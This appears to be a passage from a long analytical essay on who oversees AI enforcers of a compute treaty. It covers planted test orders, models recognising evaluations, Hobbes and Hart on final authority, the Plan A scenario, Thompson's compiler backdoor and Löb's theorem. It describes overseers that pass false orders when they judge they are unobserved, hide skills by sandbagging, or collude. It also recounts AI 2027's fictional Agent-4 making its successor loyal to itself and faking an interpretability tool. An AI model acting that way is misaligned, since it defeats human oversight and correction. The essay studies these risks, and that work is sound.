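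In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist Rahman (2012) designed a contract that gives a monitor a reason to check. In his 2010 working paper of the same title, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. She has no time to check his work. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he will report none without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting.

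Organisations already test their guards. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which adds images of bombs to the screens that airport inspectors watch, and government investigators who smuggled nuclear material across the US border to see whether guards would catch it. In New York, police investigators dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in.

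Suppose a council of states secretly plants false shutdown orders among the genuine ones to test a human reviewer. If he approves a planted order, the council cancels it before it takes effect. Suppose also that checking an order takes him one unit of effort and that one order in 20 is planted. In Rahman's scheme, he earns 20 units for blocking a planted order and 1.05 for approving a genuine one. If he checks every order, he earns an average of 2 units per order, or 1 after subtracting the effort. He also averages 1 if he approves or blocks everything unread. The three choices are equally good for him, so slightly higher rewards make checking the best one. If only one order in 1,000 were planted, he would have to earn 1,000 units for blocking it, so rare plants require very large rewards.

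The contract has to change to suit an enforcer that makes mistakes. In Rahman's model, nobody misbehaves unless the employer secretly asks them to, so an employer who has planted nothing can treat any reported violation as false. That assumption fails if the enforcer is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer would lose pay for catching a genuine error. The council should therefore base the reviewer's pay only on orders it already knows to be right or wrong, include some of each, and mix them with the other orders.

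Rahman also answers the worry that a monitor might find a shortcut that no test reveals. An undetectable shortcut must produce the same pattern of reports as honest checking, whatever the people under observation do, so it catches real violations just as often.

In the 2009 conference version, Rahman concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". For a treaty this goes slightly too far, because someone has to plant the false orders and be honest about having done so, just as Ann could take money from the till and then deny it to avoid paying Bob. Rahman avoids this problem by assuming that the employer is bound by the contract and that everyone can later verify the secret instructions. A council could come close to this by depositing a sealed list of planted orders with several governments, which would open it after the reviewer had reported. Checking whether an order is on a list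 takes much less skill than auditing a machine.

The scheme's main weakness is collusion, in which guardians who should check one another cooperate against those they protect. If someone on the council tells the reviewer which orders are plants, the reviewer can collect his pay without checking anything. Rahman concedes that his contracts don't prevent this unless further conditions hold. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic about chains of guardians who care only about money and can bribe their neighbours. He concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments are capped.

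A machine overseer does not need pay to motivate it, though its supplier could receive the rewards. Planted orders would mainly measure its miss rate and show whether several overseers miss the same orders. In the worked example, all layers miss the same 2% of wrongs. To be 95% confident that the true rate of shared misses is below 2%, the council would need to plant about 150 orders and have at least one layer catch each of them.

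### When the overseer recognises the test

A planted order is a fair test only if the overseer can't tell it from a genuine one. Many AI models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models read records of AI conversations and estimated whether each came from a test or from real use. The most advanced models did much better than chance. Four openly available models scored 0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

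Some models mention during a test that they suspect they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of the records from one safety evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the results to be reliable.

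Suppose a machine overseer lets false orders through whenever it believes they are not tests. It recognises 80% of planted orders as tests and mistakes 20% of real orders for tests, which would score 0.8 on the *EvalDetectBench* scale. It would then miss 20% of the false orders planted as tests, the rate assumed in the worked example, but 80% of the false orders that are not tests. Planting more orders would only measure the misleading 20% more precisely.

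Planting false orders often might still deter such a machine. If the council plants as many false orders as the enforcer issues by mistake, one in five of the false orders that the overseer takes for genuine mistakes is a plant. A machine that expected the council to replace it for approving one plant might not take that risk. But this assumes that the machine cares about being replaced, and nobody would know whether it did.

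It is less clear that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the OpenAI and Apollo models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 experiment on openly available models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. Other evidence it cites shows that knowledge about tests can make models behave more safely even when they never mention it, so a record with no mention of tests is weak reassurance.

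The test would overstate even an honest overseer's ability if the planted orders were cruder than the enforcer's real mistakes. The council could check for this by asking other AI models to sort past orders into planted and genuine. If they succeed, the planted orders need improving, but even if they fail, the overseer might see a difference that they missed. Asking the overseer itself wouldn't settle the matter, since it could sort badly on purpose to hide the skill.

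## A last guardian that answers to no one

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a chain of overseers could work only if it ended in a last guardian, which most people would consider a defect. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after a civil war in which king and parliament had each claimed final authority, he argued that a state holds together only if someone in it has power that nobody can limit. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable now want to give part of that position to a machine.

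### Hobbes: whoever sets the limit rules

Without government, Hobbes says, nobody can enforce a promise, and each person has reason to attack others before they attack him. People escape by agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign, who may be one person or an assembly. The obvious precaution is to bind the sovereign by law. Hobbes thinks this is impossible, for reasons that he spreads over several chapters:

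1. A limit on someone's power does nothing unless somebody can judge whether he has exceeded it and punish him if he has.
2. Whoever can do that has the greater power. In chapter 20, Hobbes writes that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a greater one that can limit it.
3. That greater power is then the real sovereign. According to chapter 19, a king whose power an assembly may limit was never sovereign, because the assembly was.
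4. If the new sovereign needs a limit too, he needs a judge above him, who needs another. Chapter 29 says that this would go on "continually without end" and dissolve the state.
5. A state that holds together therefore contains a person or body with unlimited power.

The fourth step is the regress of guardians, which Hobbes used to justify obedience 133 years before Kant's essay.

Suppose the treaty behind the compute cap lets the machine shut down only training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a court can reverse a shutdown. If the machine and the court disagree about whether two merged runs count as one, the court's decision stands, so on Hobbes's account the court is the last guardian. If a council of states can overrule the court, the council is the last guardian instead. The drafters can limit the machine as tightly as they like, but each limit gives someone else the final authority.

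The argument overlooks loops. The judge above the sovereign may answer to the sovereign on other matters, and then neither has unlimited power. Hobbes knew of such arrangements but thought that divided powers destroy each other, and he blamed the English civil war on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared sovereignty. His case against loops therefore rests on history rather than logic. Supporters and critics of divided powers could both cite the United States, which has divided its powers since 1789 and has had one civil war.

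Hobbes also admits that people can imagine many evils from unlimited power. He thinks the lack of it is worse, because it means a war of everyone against his neighbour.

### Polecats and lions

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) attacks that comparison. In section 93, Locke imagines people who leave the state of nature and put everyone under law except one man, who keeps all his old freedom and gains power and impunity. He writes that they would be foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes yet think it safe to be eaten by lions. In section 137, he adds that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under that of 100,000 separate men. The separate men would get in one another's way instead of carrying out one commander's wishes.

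A machine enforcer resembles an army under one commander, because a single bad order could close all of a government's data centres. The government would have to weigh that danger against the danger that, without the enforcer, a rival could secretly train a forbidden model. Locke thought an unlimited ruler was worse than none, but his ranking depends on the dangers people pose to each other being minor. If one forbidden training run could endanger everybody, as Scher and colleagues fear, then an enforcer with unlimited power that reliably prevented such runs might be worth having. Hobbes and Locke mostly agree about what an unlimited ruler could do, but they disagree about how bad life is without one. Nobody knows how bad it would be to develop advanced AI without such an enforcer.

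Locke wants the people to judge their rulers, since the people gave them power in trust and can take it back. Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), argues that Hobbes's own premises lead to a similar conclusion. Hobbes lets subjects defend their lives even against the sovereign, and says they must obey him only as long as he can protect them. Each subject therefore has to keep judging whether obedience still serves his survival. The sovereign's power consists of his subjects' obedience, so he falls if enough of them decide against him, and this means he is not the last judge. Hampton concludes that Hobbes fails to justify an absolute ruler, and that his ruler is closer to an agent whom the people employ.

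This check restrains every human ruler to some degree, because even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers. A chip that halts a training run needs no soldier to obey it, though for now its operators could still cut off its electricity or withhold its updates. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a later stage, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution could then automate everything it needs to survive. Its subjects could not bring it down by disobeying, so Hampton's objection would no longer apply, and Hobbes's absolute sovereign might become possible for the first time.

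### A rule at the top instead of a ruler

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin based his definition of law on Hobbes's idea of the sovereign. He defined a law as a command from a superior who can punish disobedience, and the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. Austin called supreme power limited by law "a flat contradiction in terms". He had trouble identifying the sovereign in Britain, and settled on the king, the peers and the people who elected the House of Commons.

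H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system needs no such commander. He imagines a country whose king, Rex I, dies and leaves the throne to his son. Rex II's first order is law at once, although nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying him, because the country accepts a rule that the eldest son succeeds. Accepted rules can also limit a lawmaker. If judges accept a rule that laws on religion are void, they will refuse to apply such a law, and they can do this without commanding the lawmaker. Hart adds that if the voters are sovereign, as in Austin's account of Britain, then most of society habitually obeys itself, and only a rule can determine when the voters are acting as lawmakers.

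Hart puts a "rule of recognition", which officials use to decide what counts as law, at the top of a legal system. We can trace a by-law to a statute and the statute to that rule, but we can't ask whether the rule of recognition is legally valid. It exists because officials follow it and criticise those who don't. So the chain of legal authority ends in a shared practice, with nobody above the law.

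The rule for the compute cap might be that it is whatever limit seven of the council's nine members last signed. No member then has unlimited power, and nobody outside commands the council. This answers Austin better than it answers Juvenal, because somebody still has to interpret the rule and may lie about what it means.

Hart discusses this too, using the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the players can still say that he misapplied the scoring rule, which would make no sense if the score were whatever he declared. A machine with the final say can also be wrong under the treaty, and everyone may know it. Knowing this does not reopen a data centre the machine has closed, but it does give officials a reason to stop accepting the machine's rulings.

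Officials lose the option of refusing an abusive order if the rule of recognition is in firmware. Suppose seven council members sign an update that exempts their own countries from the cap. Human officials could see that the seven had abused the rule, and might refuse to carry out the update. A guarantee processor of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose would check the signatures and install it.

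### A ruler that needs no heir

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a state needs an "artificial eternity" or its people return to war whenever a ruler dies. A right of succession provides this, but it does not guarantee that the heir resembles his father. A machine could avoid this problem by doing without heirs.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to write down a detailed set of goals and have an institution pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Digital error correction, which stores data with enough redundancy to repair damage, would keep the text of the goals intact. Copies in many places would protect it from anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. Human officials have desires of their own, such as for status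 and survival, while an AI might have none beyond the goals it was given. Its makers could also test it in thousands of simulated crises, which isn't possible with a human ruler.

Even if the text of an AI's goals never changes, the AI may come to understand them differently as it learns, and so behave differently. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies. Before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the AI with the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and let them debate. It could regularly reset the AIs that do routine work. Where a task needs long experience, less experienced AIs could supervise and retest the one doing it. Many copies could also vote on decisions.

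Voting works well against random drift. If each of nine copies has a 5% chance of having drifted, and they drift independently, a majority has drifted in only about one case in 30,000. But all nine would share any mistake in the original goals, and the paper claims only that voting removes drift that is effectively random.

The remedies could make such a mistake harder to correct. Suppose that a cap of 10^24 FLOP makes sense in 2040, and that by 2140 people have learned to train much larger models safely. A fresh copy with the values of 2040 might see this and agree to lift the cap. But if its makers wrote the number into its goals instead of the reason for the number, the copy would treat every argument for lifting the cap as an attempt to corrupt its values. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that a sufficiently cautious institution could shield its AIs from reasoning that might change their values,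 which at the extreme would halt progress in philosophy. It also warns that stable institutions with poorly chosen, inflexible values could pose an existential risk.

These claims are about whether such an institution is feasible, not whether anyone could build one soon. They assume a solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intended. Finnveden and his co-authors say that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another.

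They describe a compromise, an institution whose values only certain people can change. For example, a treaty could let a quorum of states rewrite the machine's goals. That would allow correction, but by Hobbes's reasoning it would also make the states that can form the quorum the last guardians. A rival could then try to capture them.

### From inspection to a final say

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how a machine might reach this position. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario of a policy they call Plan A. It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They think companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and that racing to do so would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish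 their AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the sequence. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, contributed some text to the scenario but is not one of its authors. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they would raise a shared limit on AI ability, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the most brilliant humans. For up to ten years, millions or billions of these AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries watched them and reported anything suspicious to people.

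Then, perhaps around 2040, once people were "very certain" that the AIs were fully aligned, they would hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Humans would keep the policy layer, so a president would still make day-to-day decisions. But an aligned AI would control the missiles, and it would refuse to launch them if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike for no reason. Alexander's reason is that by then the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war and cheating on the deal, would come from humans with bad aims.

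Since the AI can limit the president, Hobbes would call it sovereign over launches. The split between layers narrows its power, provided that someone can say which decisions belong to which layer. It is unclear, for example, whether policy includes raising the alert level or firing back after an attack that only one radar has detected. If the AI draws the line, it can move any decision into its own layer by calling it dangerous, while a president with that power could move the launch into his. A fixed list, as Hart would suggest, could settle most cases in advance, though someone would still have to interpret the borderline ones. An AI that controls the missiles could presumably fire them as well, so only its values limit it to a veto.

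There might also be several machines at the top. Alexander expects countries, companies or individuals to put their own values into their AIs, which would settle conflicts through bargaining that people could not follow. These AIs might check one another or collude against everyone else.

### How much trust "trustless" inspection needs

Alexander describes the inspection stage as "trustless", meaning each side gains from the deal even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. Each government would send its own auditors to the other's data centres, and eventually either government could halt the other's chips there at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to become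 dangerous. In a country with ten million AI chips, that remainder would be 150,000. Scher and colleagues would allow 16 chips outside monitored facilities.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, denies that this arrangement is trustless. The two governments would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying activities, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

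Some items on this list are less troubling because a government can check them. It can send inspectors it trusts and compare declarations with chip makers' sales records. It can also examine the devices itself, though it might miss hidden flaws. It has no comparable remedy for disputes, because the other side would not accept its judge. So the word "trustless" describes the counting of chips fairly well, but is much less accurate for the decision about what the count means.

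*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, focuses on that gap. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release in 2031. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critique objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. Without a procedure, the only remaining sanction is what the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which either side can destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, but the evidence that an AI is dangerous might be only the divided opinion of a panel of experts.

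One of the scenario's authors replied beneath the critique that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would adopt a better design if someone offered one. He argued that even without a better design, published research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. That is a fair defence of the deal as a stopgap, but a weaker defence of the later handover, because a body with no procedure for banning a training method also has no procedure for appointing a sovereign.

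The critique also argues that the inspectors would themselves become a danger, because government monitors would have physical access to almost everything people ask of AI. Only 100,000 chips' worth of computing would come with a full promise to keep no record, while 100 billion chips' worth would come with no such promise, a ratio of one to a million. A commenter added that two governments strong enough to run Plan A would always benefit more from running it without the privacy rules. The author answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with far more private computing.

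Critics and supporters of inspection agree that the tools are unfinished. Friedman points out that the scenario's own assessment lists core work as behind schedule or not yet started. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. In November, two of the scenario's authors, Dean and Larsen (2026), examined a simpler scheme in which companies log their own use of computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they concluded that the logs could not verify a slowdown against companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

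Better instruments reduce doubt but don't remove it, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation, and more inspections also meant more opportunities to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

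### Right the first time

People can correct a wrong judgement about inspections at the next negotiation, but if they wrongly judge that an AI is fully aligned, they may never be able to correct the mistake. This is a reason not to make a machine the last guardian, but it is not decisive, because human rulers with nuclear weapons can also make permanent mistakes.

Suppose that rulers last 20 years on average, and that three in ten are reckless, each with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war while in power. Over 1,000 years and 50 rulers, the chance of at least one war is about 14%. A machine with a 10% chance of having disastrous aims would be safer, if those aims would do about as much harm as the war.

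On the same numbers, however, it is better to wait. Another ten years of human rule would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the risk of war, so spending them on alignment research is worth it even if that lowers the 10% risk from the machine by only a fifth of a percentage point. Plan A allows less time because it expects the deal to decay. Friedman reports that it puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If one such failure in five led to catastrophe, waiting a decade would add almost 10 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the whole risk from the machine. The deal's instability would then be a reason to hand power to a machine that nobody can remove, before anyone is sure it can be trusted.

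In Plan A, most of the evidence that an AI could be trusted with this role would come from AIs that people do not yet fully trust, since those AIs would do the alignment research. Guards, monitors and deliberate attempts to make the AIs misbehave would all help. But ten years of good work in a guarded data centre shows how an AI behaves under guard, and it may behave differently once the handover removes the guard. Nobody can observe how an AI behaves with final control of nuclear weapons before giving it that control. People can simulate the situation instead, but a capable model may recognise the simulation as a test.

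Alexander's best case avoids some of this by replacing today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people could prove to be aligned, "or at least corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction. If the AI that holds the missiles is merely corrigible, whoever is allowed to correct it can make it launch them, and that person is the last guardian. If the AI is aligned and accepts no correction, everything depends on the proof, including whether its definition of "aligned" covers everything the people who wrote it wanted it to mean.

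## Trust in those who build the machine

A government that can't tell whether a machine enforcer is aligned might instead trust those who built it. But builders use tools that other people made, and they train models partly on text that earlier models wrote. This creates a second regress of guardians. Unlike the first, which goes from the machine to its overseer and then to the overseer's overseer, this one goes back in time through the machine's designers, the training data and software they used, and the AIs that helped them.

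The regress can't go back forever, because people have been programming computers only since the 1940s. It ends with old programs and their authors, whom nobody can oversee now. This matters because a flaw can pass from one generation of software to the next without appearing in anything people read.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs and that hardly anyone reads. In his published prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in three stages how someone can tamper with a compiler to deceive everyone who uses it.

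He starts with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry and copy any amount of extra text.

The next stage concerns compilers that compile themselves. The C compiler is written in C, so each version translates the source code of the next. Suppose a programmer wants \v to stand for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler translates \v correctly, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with \v. From then on the source code defines \v only as \v, but the number 11 remains in the executable, and each version passes it to the next.

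In the last stage, Thompson uses this to break into computers. He adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and mistranslates it, so that it accepts a password he knows as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he adds a second piece of code, which recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces whenever it translates a clean version. He compiles this once, installs the result and deletes both pieces from the source code. Thompson can still log in as any user, although the source code of both programs is now clean.

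Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* reports that Thompson tried this attack on an experimental victim, who never noticed. The victim examined the executables with a disassembler, which turns machine instructions back into readable form, but the compiler had rigged the disassembler too. Thompson adds that an attacker could do the same with other tools or with the lowest-level instructions inside a chip, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

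The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips would run open-source firmware, which every government could read. Suppose a corrupted compiler recognises this firmware and adds an instruction to ignore training runs in one country. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Delhi read the same clean source code, compile it with this compiler and get identical executables. The match reassures them even though all three copies contain the added instruction.

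Thompson's moral is "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." If states took this literally, each would write its own compiler, make its own chips, and trust only the enforcer it had built. The subtitle of his article suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, which rival governments can't do. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, draws the more practical lesson of treating important computer systems as untrustworthy and putting independent limits on what they can do. Putting such limits on an enforcer would again require overseers.

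### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation, describes a defence against Thompson's attack that needs only a second compiler. Schneier writes that everyone in computer security "knew" there was no defence.

Suppose a government wants to check compiler A. It has A's source code, and also the source code of A's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced A. The parent is often just an earlier version of A. The government picks a second compiler that other people wrote, and then takes three steps:

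1. It translates the parent's source code with the second compiler. This produces a stand-in for the parent. The stand-in's machine instructions differ from the real parent's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave in the same way.
2. It translates A's source code with the stand-in.
3. It compares the result with A, bit by bit.

Two compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same input, so the stand-in should turn A's source code into exactly the file that the real parent produced. If A contains hidden code of Thompson's kind, the stand-in should not insert it, and the two files will differ.

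Wheeler gives three formal proofs, produced with an automated theorem prover. The most important shows that if the files match, A's source code accurately represents A. Another shows that the files always match when nothing is wrong, provided the parent is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. The third gives conditions under which the parent corresponds to its own source code. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler he chose because it was corrupt. With GCC, many attempts that should have produced a match did not, and he and a colleague had to work out why. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but is not by itself evidence of sabotage.

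The proofs rest on assumptions, and an attacker has to make one of them false. The second compiler must be able to translate the parent's source code, and it must not contain hidden code that interferes with this particular test. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* points out that even a malicious compiler will do if its tricks don't affect the comparison. An attacker now has to corrupt two compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack or write it himself. The second compiler can be slow and primitive, since it only has to translate one program. An old compiler is a good choice because nobody could have rigged it to recognise software that did not yet exist.

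This test suits a treaty between rivals unusually well, because Beijing can run it with a compiler written in China and Washington with one of its own. Neither has to trust the other's compiler, or even the other's report of the result. Independence is hard to establish for layers of AI overseers, but it is easier to get here because each government can choose the second compiler in secret.

A match, however, only lets people check a compiler by reading its source code. They still have to read it and notice anything harmful. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly modified the programs it compiled by adding calls that collect usage data. Double-compiling would not normally detect that.

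Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a message to a mailing list, objected that the chain of trust continues in both directions beyond the compiler, until someone takes something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that the test can count other components as part of the "compiler", in principle even hardware. But chip designers often cannot legally learn what is inside the ready-made circuit blocks they license, and it is much harder to establish that two chips are the same than that two files are. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a way to sabotage a processor that a single factory employee could carry out. Such an attack may need only one extra gate, a few transistors that perform a single logical operation. Researchers in Switzerland and the United States have since developed an X-ray technique that might image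 a whole chip without damaging it. Until something like that works routinely, a government can check the guarantee processor's firmware much more thoroughly than the processor itself.

### Why nobody can recompile a neural network

If the enforcer is a machine-learning system, its weights correspond to the executable, and its training program and data correspond to the source code. A government might hope to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the enforcer's.

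Rounding makes this difficult. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A large training run spreads its additions over thousands of chips, which may not finish in the same order each time, so two runs can diverge even if nobody has tampered with them. Engineers can make the order the same every time, but this slows training. Wheeler's method relies on reaching the same result by a second, independent route, and even with the order fixed, a separately written training program or a different type of chip will usually round differently.

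Repeating a training run can also take a lot of time and compute. The data centre in the earlier example, which sustains 4 × 10^18 operations a second, could repeat a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If the enforcer took 10^26 FLOP to train, repeating the run would take more than nine months and, unless the treaty made an exception, would break the cap that the enforcer enforces.

If a government overcomes all this and the weights match, it knows that nobody altered them after the declared training run. But a match reveals much less about a neural network than about a compiler, because someone who reads a compiler's source code can work out what the compiler will do, whereas reading the training data doesn't show what a model will do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, explains that a company can write down a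 model's goals and principles and try to train the model to adopt them, "but they can't check to see whether or not it worked". Repeating the training run perfectly would also reproduce any aim that training had instilled by accident and any hidden trigger that someone had planted in the data.

Earlier AIs can plant such things too. Developers use existing models to write training data and to grade a new model's answers, so a model depends on earlier models much as a compiler depends on earlier compilers. In one passage of *AI 2027*, a few people at an AI company make its models secretly loyal to them and ask those models to build the next generation with the same loyalty. This works like Thompson's second piece of code, with a model in place of the compiler. In the main story, a model called Agent-4, which does most of its company's research, tries to make its successor serve Agent-4 instead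 of the company, without any human having planned it. In one version of the story it succeeds, and the successor gives the company a fake instrument for reading its thoughts. The instrument gives accurate results in every test case but falsely shows the successor's thoughts to be harmless, much as Thompson's compiler rigged the disassembler.

The more AIs contribute to building AIs, the more plausible it becomes that a model could shape its successor, though much depends on which tasks it does. Suppose a company lets its current model lead a quarter of the research on the next one. The model has little chance to shape its successor if it runs experiments but never touches the training data, and a very good chance if all it does is choose that data. A government that wants to judge the danger therefore needs to know what the model does as well as how much. It also needs to get this information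 from a source other than the model, which would otherwise be assessing its own work.

### Can a machine vouch for its successor?

An enforcer that must last for decades will need replacing, and an advanced one might design its own replacement. Ideally, it would prove that the replacement is safe before handing over control. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits such proofs.

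Let T be a formal theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and let it be strong enough to do arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement in T's language. To say that T's proofs are sound is to say that □φ → φ holds for every φ, or in words, that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

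The proof is short given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T\* be T plus the assumption that φ is false. T\* then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding the assumption that φ is false cannot produce a contradiction, so T\* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T\* is therefore inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false thus contradicts T, so T proves φ.

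*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to machines that build machines. Its agents "tile" if each one approves a successor like itself, so that the pattern repeats. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal theory T that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, particularly if the successor is cleverer, but it knows that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action serves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "T proves that this action serves the goal" to "this action serves the goal". That step is □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem shows that T can't prove it in general.

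The theory T cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger theory can. Let T₁ be T with that statement added as an axiom. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but only an agent with a still stronger theory, T₂, can approve one that uses T₁. Each successor must therefore use a weaker theory than its predecessor. An enforcer that started with T₄₀ and replaced itself every three months would be down to T after ten years, and that version could not approve another replacement like itself. Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the problem. No theory in the sequence can prove that everything the strongest one proves is true, so the first agent has to accept that theory because its human builders chose it.

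The 2013 paper already contains repairs, though Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that these only partly address the underlying puzzle. One adds an unspecified number to the theory, which in effect counts the remaining steps of trust, so that an agent and its successor can use the same theory. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues recovered more in *Logical Induction* (2016) by giving up certainty. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, like prices in a market that no trader with limited computing power can exploit forever. It learns to trust its later self, roughly in the sense that if it finds out it will later assign a statement a high probability, it already does so now. But this holds only in the long run, with no guarantee of when, and the algorithm is much too slow to use. The result also concerns trust in the reasoner's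 own future beliefs, not in the aims of a different machine.

Löb's theorem wouldn't affect most enforcers, because governments would judge them by evidence, not proof. If an enforcer makes no mistakes on 3,000 training runs whose size the testers know, the testers can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 0.1% of similar runs. The theorem also doesn't prevent an engineer from proving that a particular piece of firmware stops every run at 10^24 FLOP. It does rule out a general guarantee, from within the same theory, that everything a successor proves will be true, but only an enforcer that approves its own replacements by proof would need that guarantee.

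Statistical trust also weakens over generations, though for another reason. Suppose each replacement has a 99% chance of keeping the original aims, independently of the others. The chance that forty in a row keep them is only 67%. Raising this to 95% would require each replacement to succeed about 99.87% of the time, and establishing that figure by trial would take more than 2,000 replacements without a failure, which is not feasible. It would be better for people to test every new version against the original requirements, and never to accept one just because its predecessor approved it. People would then have a chance to catch a failure at each replacement, although tests miss some failures and a capable model may recognise when it is being tested.

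### Enforcers built by rivals

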